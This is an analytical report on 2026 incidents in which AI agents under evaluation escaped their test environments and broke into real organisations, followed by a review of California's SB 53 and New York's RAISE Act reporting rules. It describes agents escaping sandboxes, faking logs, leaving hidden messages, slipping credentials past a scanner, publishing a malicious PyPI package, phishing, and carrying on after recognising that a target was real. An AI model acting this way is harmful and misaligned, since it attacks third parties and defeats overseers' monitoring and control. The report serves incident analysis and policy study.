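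OpenAI has not identified this model as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, and the two may be different, but the lesson about persistence applied to both. OpenAI had used its experience with the long-horizon model to monitor that model better, but no such monitor was running on the ExploitGym tests in July.

### Whether earlier sharing would have helped

Other developers could have known very little of this. JFrog learned of the first server flaw on 6 July, and ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. The long-horizon model's GitHub post was public for a short time. Other contestants saw it and used its method, and six later record entries cite it, including one from an AI model made by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. The method spread quickly through this informal channel, but the news that a model had broken out of its sandbox to post it stayed inside OpenAI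 until 20 July. No published account describes a warning to other developers before the break-in.

The case for earlier sharing is strongest within OpenAI itself. The people who handled the July outage would have had good reason to keep the tests switched off if the team that saw the message board in May had told them about it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate is generous because OpenAI had improved the monitoring with this incident in mind. It also assumes that the people on call would have stopped the run, which they had not done in June.

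A warning to Hugging Face in late May might have helped too. The company could have searched its site for exposed credentials, such as the 14 that agents found in a public dataset there on 10 July. But agents this persistent might have found others elsewhere. It is also unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew in May that agents were using Hugging Face accounts, since OpenAI may have discovered this only in its later investigation.

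Telling other developers would probably not have prevented this break-in, because the agents and the server were OpenAI's, but it could have protected somebody else. METR notes reports of similar message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the behaviour was not unique to OpenAI's agents. A developer that had already seen such a board might also have persuaded OpenAI to take its own board more seriously, though the record does not show whether OpenAI would have listened.

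The two companies missed another opportunity on 17 July, when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. If they had compared technical details then, OpenAI might have stopped the tests two days sooner, provided Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI server's name in its logs. Neither company's account establishes that it had. By 19 July, the agents had taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked computers.

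### An accident and a near miss

For Hugging Face, the event was an accident rather than a near miss. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of private data. Staff had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. California nevertheless found that the event fell below its reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified EU authorities.

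The break-in was also a near miss for a much worse event. The agents had obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems, internal messaging and source code. They edited a private code repository and proposed a change, but nobody merged it into the company's software. An intruder with the same access and a different aim might have tried to tamper with models or software that other people download. The agents were trying to pass a test, which may explain much of their restraint, but a developer can't count on the next agents having such a narrow goal.

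Luck may also have limited the damage. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including every one METR identified as a main coordinator. The attack had already weakened considerably when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. METR does not know why the first group stopped, but thinks an outside process probably killed them, since they showed no sign of expecting to run out of time. It is therefore unclear whether a safeguard or chance limited the damage.

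The agents also came close to causing harm inside OpenAI. They planted tampered software on the package server under a trusted name, where other test runs could have loaded it. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. If OpenAI had published a separate report of this event, it would have been a good example of a near-miss report, with a clear hazard and no known harm.

### Changes after the break-in

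Hugging Face made its first repairs before it knew who was responsible. It fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, tightened the controls on its clusters, and changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the server flaws and test patches, which should also help other organisations that use the same software. Other developers began reviewing their own past logs.

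OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and removed the package server from the research environment. Five days later it stopped all work with the research model and its derivatives. It also paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when the August report came out. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. New training is meant to reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible.

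These are OpenAI's own descriptions of the repairs, which METR did not assess. Some were unfinished in August. OpenAI was still drawing up the repair that matters most for near misses, a set of rules on which events staff must escalate. The rules are to cover attempts to get around a boundary, whether or not they succeed, so a failed escape like that of 8 May would reach people with the authority to stop a run. The plan also covers notifying affected parties where appropriate, but it does not commit OpenAI to telling other developers about an attempt that affected nobody outside the company.

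## How long developers took to find and disclose unauthorized actions

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face led Anthropic to check whether its own agents had done anything similar. It found that three of its models had broken into outside organisations. By 18 September, OpenAI, Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins of the same kind, and all of them took place in cybersecurity tests run by one contractor, the Israeli company Irregular.

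### Four dates for each case

In the table, detection means the day when the developer or the evaluator found out.

| Developer and test | Event | Detection | Notice to the party affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at Irregular | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July (one of three organisations still unreached on 30 July) | 30 July |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | May, in a press account | 29 July at the latest | By 4 August | 4 August |
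| Meta, at Irregular | May, in a press account | Late July | Date not given | 5 August |
| Google, at Irregular | May | Late July | Date not given | 18 September |
| OpenAI and another developer, at the UK AI Security Institute | 25 July at the earliest | 28 July | Date not given | By 4 August |

Most of these dates come from the companies. Anthropic published its dates in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An OpenAI post (2026) covers the company's own case at Irregular and relays the findings of the UK institute, a government body that tests models. Irregular supplied the late July date for Meta and Google. None of the dates comes from an organisation that the models broke into.

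The longest delays came before anyone knew that something had happened. Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to find its earliest case (it gave only the month in which the case occurred). It then contacted the victims within three days and went public three days after that. OpenAI published six days after Irregular alerted it. Google took longer to disclose what it knew. It publicly confirmed the break-ins at least 110 days after they happened, and it had known about them for at least 49 of those days.

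Some press reports disagree with the companies' accounts. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* suggested that Google's case might be the earliest, but Anthropic's first one was in April. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dated the break-ins at all four developers to May. That cannot be right for Anthropic, so the May dates for OpenAI and Meta are uncertain too. The seven weeks in Constantin's title is correct as the gap between Anthropic's announcement and Google's, which were 50 days apart, but it doesn't show how long any one company waited to disclose.

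In another case, an OpenAI model gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 72 to 101 days later. It is unclear from these dates alone how much of that time passed before OpenAI found out. Anthropic made further disclosures in October, about visa applications by test models and a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

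### Anthropic's search of its old logs

Anthropic began its look-back review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It searched the logs of its cybersecurity evaluations for signs that Claude had reached the internet from machines that should have been sealed off. Staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all cyber evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs.

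All three incidents happened while Claude was using Irregular's test environment, so Anthropic's cases involve the same contractor as Meta's and Google's. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic stated in its instructions that there was no internet access, but the environment had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

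In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that in every run it eventually recognised that the company was real and kept going.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, expecting a fictional company's computers to install it. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the security company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then dismissed that possibility, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026, which it took as proof that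 the setting was staged.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own when it worked out that the company had no connection to the exercise. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts Google's Gemini, which stopped, with Claude, which did not. This description of Claude is true of Opus 4.7 but not of the research model.

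Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so ordinary spot checks would probably have missed them. Someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have needed to read about 55,000, and they would still have had to recognise the problem. OpenAI's announcement helped by giving Anthropic something specific to look for, namely internet connections from machines that should not have had any.

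Irregular similarly says it didn't notice the incidents because its logs are full of hacking by design and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. That is a fair explanation for missing them in the transcripts, but a weaker excuse for missing the open internet connection, which someone could have found by testing the machines before any model used them. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and monitored the runs live.

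Outsiders had some chance to notice the attack at the time. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular learned of the open connection until July. The two victims Anthropic reached had not detected anything. A register that accepted reports from outsiders would not have helped much unless an outsider had traced the attack to Claude.

The review was also limited to cybersecurity evaluations, so it was not designed to find unauthorized actions in other kinds of work. Anthropic was searching its own records, and when it published the results, it was in talks with METR about an independent review that would include access to all the transcripts. Anthropic had reported a fourth hacking incident by mid-September, according to ETV Bharat.

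### How the warning reached other clients

Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its own logs. On 29 July it told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website, again because the site shared a name with the fictional target. Meta and Google also learned of their cases from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026).

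Anthropic's look-back prompted Irregular, the developers' shared contractor, to conduct its own, which uncovered the cases at OpenAI, Meta and Google. The warning passed between rival developers through Irregular, reaching OpenAI in two days and Meta and Google within four.

Constantin writes that Irregular told all four developers in late July, but Anthropic says it told Irregular. On that account, Anthropic gets the credit for detection in its own case. Irregular was running the same flawed tests for four clients, so it was best placed to spot a pattern, yet it found the flaw only after a client had searched its own logs.

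The warning came too late to prevent the break-ins. The best chance to prevent them was in April. If someone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the first intrusion then, Irregular could have closed the connection before it tested Gemini in May. Better rules on sharing would have made no difference at that point, because nobody had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not say in their posts what Irregular's contracts allowed it to tell one client about another. OpenAI wrote on 4 August that Irregular had also communicated about related incidents at other developers. Anthropic had made its own public disclosure by then, so this does not show that Irregular would have named one client to another while the matter was still private.

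Irregular waited until its customers had commented publicly before publishing *Addressing Recent Incidents* in mid-August, "out of respect for their respective processes". In the post, it called for clearer ways to coordinate across organisations and for advance agreements on sharing evidence such as transcripts. That suggests it had no satisfactory agreement of this kind in July. A contractor that depends on developers for its income also has a reason to let them decide when the public finds out.

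### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed its case after a news report. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had changed the other company's internal systems. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and acknowledged that the model had exploited a security vulnerability, but did not mention any changes. Altering a company's systems is usually more serious than only viewing them, but the claim that the model did so comes from one unnamed person.

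Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's confirmation to Wednesday 5 August. Fortune (2026) dates the original news report to Thursday, which is probably a mistake, since Meta had already confirmed the story by then.

Google waited much longer to disclose its three break-ins. It learned of them at the end of July and confirmed them on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that in one case Gemini guessed a password to get into the service of a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In the other two cases, it searched the web for the name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them to log in. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases, that the three companies had been made aware, and that it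 had notified authorities, which the article does not name.

Google saw no need for public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). ETV Bharat reports that Google's reason was that its safety checks had worked as intended. This is a weak argument for silence, because the test's isolation had failed and, on Google's own account, the damage was limited by the model stopping on its own. Opus 4.7 carried on in a very similar situation, so other developers would have good reason to ask what led Gemini to stop and how far it had got by then.

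The four developers' figures add up to eight breached organisations or websites. There were probably fewer separate victims, because Irregular wrote that different models had attacked the same domain. The owner of that domain may have heard from several developers about the same weak website.

### What Irregular has disclosed

Martin asked Irregular on or before 7 August whether any other clients were affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not give further details. By then, Irregular had told Google about the Gemini break-ins.

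Irregular said it had timed its mid-August post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly for another month. In the same post, Irregular wrote, more accurately, that the timing had let "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures. Readers who believed the first statement would have concluded that no more cases were coming.

Irregular also claimed that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario and that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic describes three different scenarios, only one of which involved the shared company name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that a shared root cause does not make several events one incident. He is right, and the distinction matters because a register would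 list one entry if it counted causes, four if it counted developers, and eight if it counted breaches.

Woodward also complained that the post had no dates and that nothing in it was "falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular wrote that it had ensured the affected third parties were notified, though it did not say when or by whom. The Record incorrectly reports that Irregular did not say whether they had been notified.

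In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a fuller explanation in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, attributing the break-ins to human error and time pressure. This fits with Irregular's statement in its August post that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Developers presumably have some influence over those deadlines, so they may be partly responsible for the pressure. Lahav added that Irregular had solved the problem on "the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day Irregular heard about it, because the connection had been open at least some of the time since April.

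Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. That removes the immediate hazard but makes the tests somewhat less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Lahav and the UK institute have both argued that controlled access may be the best way to test some models.

### The UK government's test

The UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack but not how they were allowed to use the open internet. In a test that began on 25 July, it found 19 events in which models went beyond what it had authorised.

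OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the events, and another developer's models for the rest. Martin reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to its developers. In one of the OpenAI events, the model used an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view. In the other OpenAI event, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The setup didn't work, and there was no evidence that any outside system had contacted the server. The server event is one of the clearest near misses made public in 2026, because the agent crossed a boundary and created a real hazard, but no harm resulted.

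The institute detected the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August. According to The Record, the institute used its report to name the models, count and describe the events, say when it had detected them, and promise an independent review. The institute also told The Record that it had found no harm and had notified the people and platforms involved.

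It was faster than Irregular in large part because its monitoring worked on the day. It may also have been open partly because a public body does not lose customers when it describes a failed test, although it could lose the trust of developers who give it access to their models.

### Whether publicity was enough

Publicity worked quickly in July, which is the argument for relying on it. Within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had searched its logs, told its contractor and published the results, and OpenAI had learned of another case of its own. Anthropic presents the search as a response to OpenAI's disclosure and does not mention any order from a regulator. It also encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. A confidential report to a government agency might have led to the same searches, but only if the agency had passed on the details within days.

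But this success depended on Hugging Face being unusually alert. If it had been as unaware of its intruder as the victims that Anthropic reached, OpenAI might still have found the break-in through its own monitoring, though it would have been under less pressure to announce it the next day.

The opposing view is that the delays show that voluntary disclosure is failing. Google's delay is the best evidence for this, because the company knew for seven weeks and spoke only after a newspaper had the story. Meta's confirmation also followed a news report, although it came much sooner. The Record noted that, as of mid-August, neither Irregular nor its clients had said publicly whether they had told regulators.

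A duty to report would have shortened only part of these delays. More than 90% of the time between Anthropic's earliest break-in and its announcement passed before Anthropic knew about the break-in. A rule requiring companies to disclose break-ins publicly as soon as they discovered them would have brought Anthropic's announcement forward by at most six days and Google's by at least seven weeks. A requirement to check that test machines are isolated, or to monitor them while agents are running, could have shortened Anthropic's delay by about three months and perhaps spared Google's victims altogether.

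Google's silence also did less practical harm than the length of the delay suggests. Irregular had fixed the fault and told the other affected developers by early August, so they did not need Google's announcement to protect themselves. Developers that used other contractors could work from Anthropic's detailed account, but they lacked evidence about how Gemini behaved. The public did not know the break-ins had happened, so it could not ask Google about them.

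Voluntary disclosure is also hard to judge from public cases, because a company that searches its logs and says nothing leaves no public trace. For six weeks, anyone counting announcements would have found three affected clients of Irregular instead of four. Globes had named Google as one of Irregular's customers on 11 August, which was a reason to ask whether Google was affected, but outsiders had no way to check. Without the Wall Street Journal's report, Google's case might still be missing from the count.

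## State registers in California and New York

California already had a mandatory register for serious AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, but state officials concluded that the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a much shorter reporting deadline, but its threshold may be just as high.

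### Who must report, and where the reports go

The reporting duty in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers have the same duty, but the statute penalizes only large ones for failing to report.

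A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. It would still have to report to Cal OES within the 15 days, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers ahead of the final votes.

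The report can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. The developer does not have to explain the cause, which safeguards held, or what it has changed since. It may send an amended report if it learns more, but the statute gives Cal OES no express power to demand one.

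Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential online portal open to developers and the public. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. A victim such as Hugging Face could therefore file a report with no assurance that anyone would review it.

All of these reports are exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security, but other developers are not among the listed recipients. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The committee expected the public to see this report too, but a developer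 that wanted to check its own systems for a fault that another developer had reported would probably need more detail, and sooner.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be fined. The law keeps reports from the public but contains no safe harbour, so it does not bar the state from using a report against the developer that filed it.

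### The four kinds of incident, applied to Hugging Face

The definitions use the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

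| Critical safety incident | Harm required | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it, on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion | The conduct fits, but the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
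| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Under this law, even the theft of a company's most capable model would be reportable as a weights incident only if it led to death or injury.

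The break-in was a cyberattack by agents that had evaded their developer's control, the kind of conduct the definition of catastrophic risk describes. But nothing the companies have published suggests damage near $1 billion, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

The loss-of-control definition comes closest to covering the event but does not, because it requires bodily injury. That is an odd requirement for agents that work entirely on computers, since the harm they do is more likely to involve data or money. An agent could take over a company's network for a week without meeting the definition.

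Only the deception definition can cover an event that harmed nobody, so it comes closest to covering near misses. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites METR's investigation and reports that OpenAI's agents left one another hidden messages and faked parts of their activity logs. They also planted tampered software under a trusted name. Some of the deception may have targeted the test's scorer rather than OpenAI's monitoring, which would weaken the case for reporting it.

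The statute's exception for evaluations covers only deception, and only where the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". Mission Local describes a broader exception, saying the law covers only incidents outside an evaluation. ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether the agents would deceive OpenAI, so the exception probably does not apply.

The remaining condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute gives no example or measure of such an increase. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to pass a test. A regulator could reply that hundreds of agents had jointly attacked a company that distributes AI models to much of the industry, and that their next goal might be more harmful. I think the regulator would have the better argument, but the wording is loose enough to support either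 side.

In another possible case, OpenAI's long-horizon model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, which is deception aimed at a control. Nobody was hurt, and whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on the same vague condition. The failed escape attempt of 8 May involved no known deception or harm, so it appears to fall outside all four definitions even though it was an obvious near miss.

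### How officials and lawmakers responded

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly committee on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but neither statement explains why the deception definition did not apply. An explanation would have helped other developers, who have to apply the same definition to their own incidents.

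Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 lets him seek penalties from a large developer that violates its own published safety framework or makes misleading statements about it, so an event that did not have to be reported could still reveal a breach of the law.

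State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed the veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The bill would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut down a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, argued that SB 1047 could have produced rules to prevent such losses of control.

These claims concern a law that never took effect, and the law could have covered the incident without preventing it. OpenAI staff had investigated an alert in June and let the tests continue, so an auditor would have had to notice a problem that the staff underestimated. Wiener also accepted the narrower wording of SB 53, and he was running for Congress when he made these remarks.

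Governor Gavin Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From 2027, the statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. Lawmakers would have to initiate any change to that definition themselves.

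Federal standards offer one other way to widen the rules. Cal OES can designate federal laws or guidance whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer may then choose to follow those instead, and breaking them violates SB 53. A designated federal standard that included near misses could therefore bind a developer, but only if the developer chose to follow it.

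### Why California made harm a condition

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the veto message, quoted in the committee's analysis, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and applied strict standards even to their most basic uses. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He then asked a group of experts for a report, and in June 2025 they recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users.

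SB 53 adopted part of that advice, but lawmakers narrowed the bill in September 2025 to meet objections from opponents. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". This last change excluded many near misses. The committee described the register's purpose as having potential harms "identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes", but if reports are mostly filed after injuries, the first will often come too late for that.

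Some people may also have misunderstood the law because of the change. A press release from Wiener on the California State Senate website gave major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of reportable incidents, without mentioning injury. Anyone relying on it would have expected the Hugging Face break-in to be reportable.

Business groups still objected after the amendments. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a separate analysis for the full Assembly, quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations. The groups argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, that a $1 million fine was too much for a paperwork error, and that companies should get at least 60 days to correct violations. Developers can amend a report, which partly addresses the concern about missing facts. The fear of fines for honest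 mistakes is harder to dismiss, because it could make developers treat reporting as a job for lawyers.

Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that without a law, competition could give developers growing reasons to cut back on safety and disclosure. This argument applies well to incident reports, but the bill does little about the problem if most embarrassing incidents fall below the reporting threshold.

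### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that it was the first major developer to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* also quotes OpenAI asking for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal controls.

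The word "could" would bring in failed attempts. OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, and probably a case in which a firewall stopped an agent's attack on another company at the last moment. It would not clearly cover the escape attempt of 8 May, in which the agent was trying to get through OpenAI's own server and had not yet threatened anyone else's data.

The quoted request is also about monitoring and does not include reporting the findings to the state. Better monitoring would still be useful, since most of the delay in the cases at the contractor Irregular came before anyone noticed the break-ins. But a developer could monitor its models carefully, find a serious near miss and tell nobody outside the company.

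According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training. SB 53 already covers incidents involving unreleased models, and a report must state whether internal use was involved. The main obstacle in July was the definitions' harm requirement, so extending the law to more stages of development would not fix the problem unless the definitions also changed.

California does not appear to have changed them by November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published that month, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do. Its summary mentions no amendment.

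### Internal-use summaries and whistleblowers

The state can also learn of a close call when there has been no critical safety incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Only staff with a specific need to know can see these summaries.

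The state could in principle learn from these summaries about models that a developer never meant to release, like the OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face. A developer's safety framework has to address the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, so a thorough assessment would discuss failed escape attempts. But the law requires a summary of the assessment, not a list of events, so a company could describe the risk as low without mentioning an attempt that its staff thought unimportant.

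The other route is through employees. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company with the authority to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not have caused harm, so an employee could report a near miss that the company had no duty to report.

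The protections are fairly strong for those who qualify:

- A developer may not punish them or use a contract to silence them.
- If a worker shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.
- Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses.

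Few people qualify, though, because the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* criticises the exclusion of thousands of other staff, along with freelancers and outside partners. Lawmakers removed contractors from coverage in the September amendments. These provisions would not have protected an Irregular employee who had noticed the open internet connection in April, or an OpenAI engineer who came across the message board while doing unrelated work.

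Employees not covered by SB 53's whistleblower protections can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects those who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. That law is less useful for near misses, because a model's failed escape attempt may not break any law. The business groups opposed special rules for AI staff, arguing that existing protections were enough and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. Such disagreement is a reason to protect people who raise concerns in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

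Oddly, the whistleblower part of the law includes damage to property in its definition of a weights incident, while the definition companies use for reporting does not. This difference affects whose job counts as dealing with critical safety incidents, but not what the company must report.

### What is known about the register in practice

Cal OES's reporting page gives no figure for reports received, and the exemption from public-records law prevents outsiders from counting them, so it is unclear whether the register has received any incident reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53.

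A qualifying incident could have happened even if the count is zero. The developer first decides whether an event meets the definitions, and if it decides the event does not, the state may never learn of it. In July, officials could form their own view of the Hugging Face break-in because the public already knew about it, but they would not have been able to do so with the escape attempt in May.

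Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach behind SB 53 as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check their claims. They see how to sort incident information as one of the design choices that California still has to make well. They are broadly favourable to the law and call it a critical first step. Several of them have worked within the system. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, co-led the expert group whose report SB 53 drew on and has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at Cal OES.

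Verification seems to be the weaker part of the process for near misses, because Cal OES can read the reports it receives but cannot compare them with events that developers never submitted. The first annual report may at least show whether developers are using the register. If it contains only one or two incidents, Cal OES will have trouble describing them usefully without identifying the company involved.

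### New York's RAISE Act

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined safety incidents more broadly. It included actual critical harm and certain events that could precede it. National Law Review lists these events as the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model. Agents breaking out of a sandbox would arguably have counted as a critical failure of controls, even if no one was hurt.

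That version never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite much of it to match California's language, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The amending bill on the New York State Senate website repeals and replaces the original article, including its definitions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York has also adopted California's term "critical safety incident". New York therefore probably now requires harm for most kinds of incident too.

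Hochul had proposed California's 15 days for New York, but lawmakers kept a faster deadline of 72 hours. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has, according to the text on the New York State Senate website. The reasonable-belief test makes it harder for a company to delay a report by extending its investigation.

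| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
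| First annual report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes, for some employees | No |

The OpenAI case shows that a reporting deadline matters little if the legal definition excludes the event. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. Had the break-in been reportable, the deadline would have been 23 July in New York and 4 August in California, but OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July. A report on the unapproved internet access of 26 May would have been more useful. If staff had recognised that access the same day and the law had covered it, the report would have been due by 29 May in New York and 10 June in California, at least a month before the break-in.

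New York may find it easier than California to extend its rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts New York's rulemaking power with California's reliance on recommendations to the Legislature. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's new office can impose further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use that power to require reports of near misses, although a developer might challenge a rule that went well beyond the incidents lawmakers defined.

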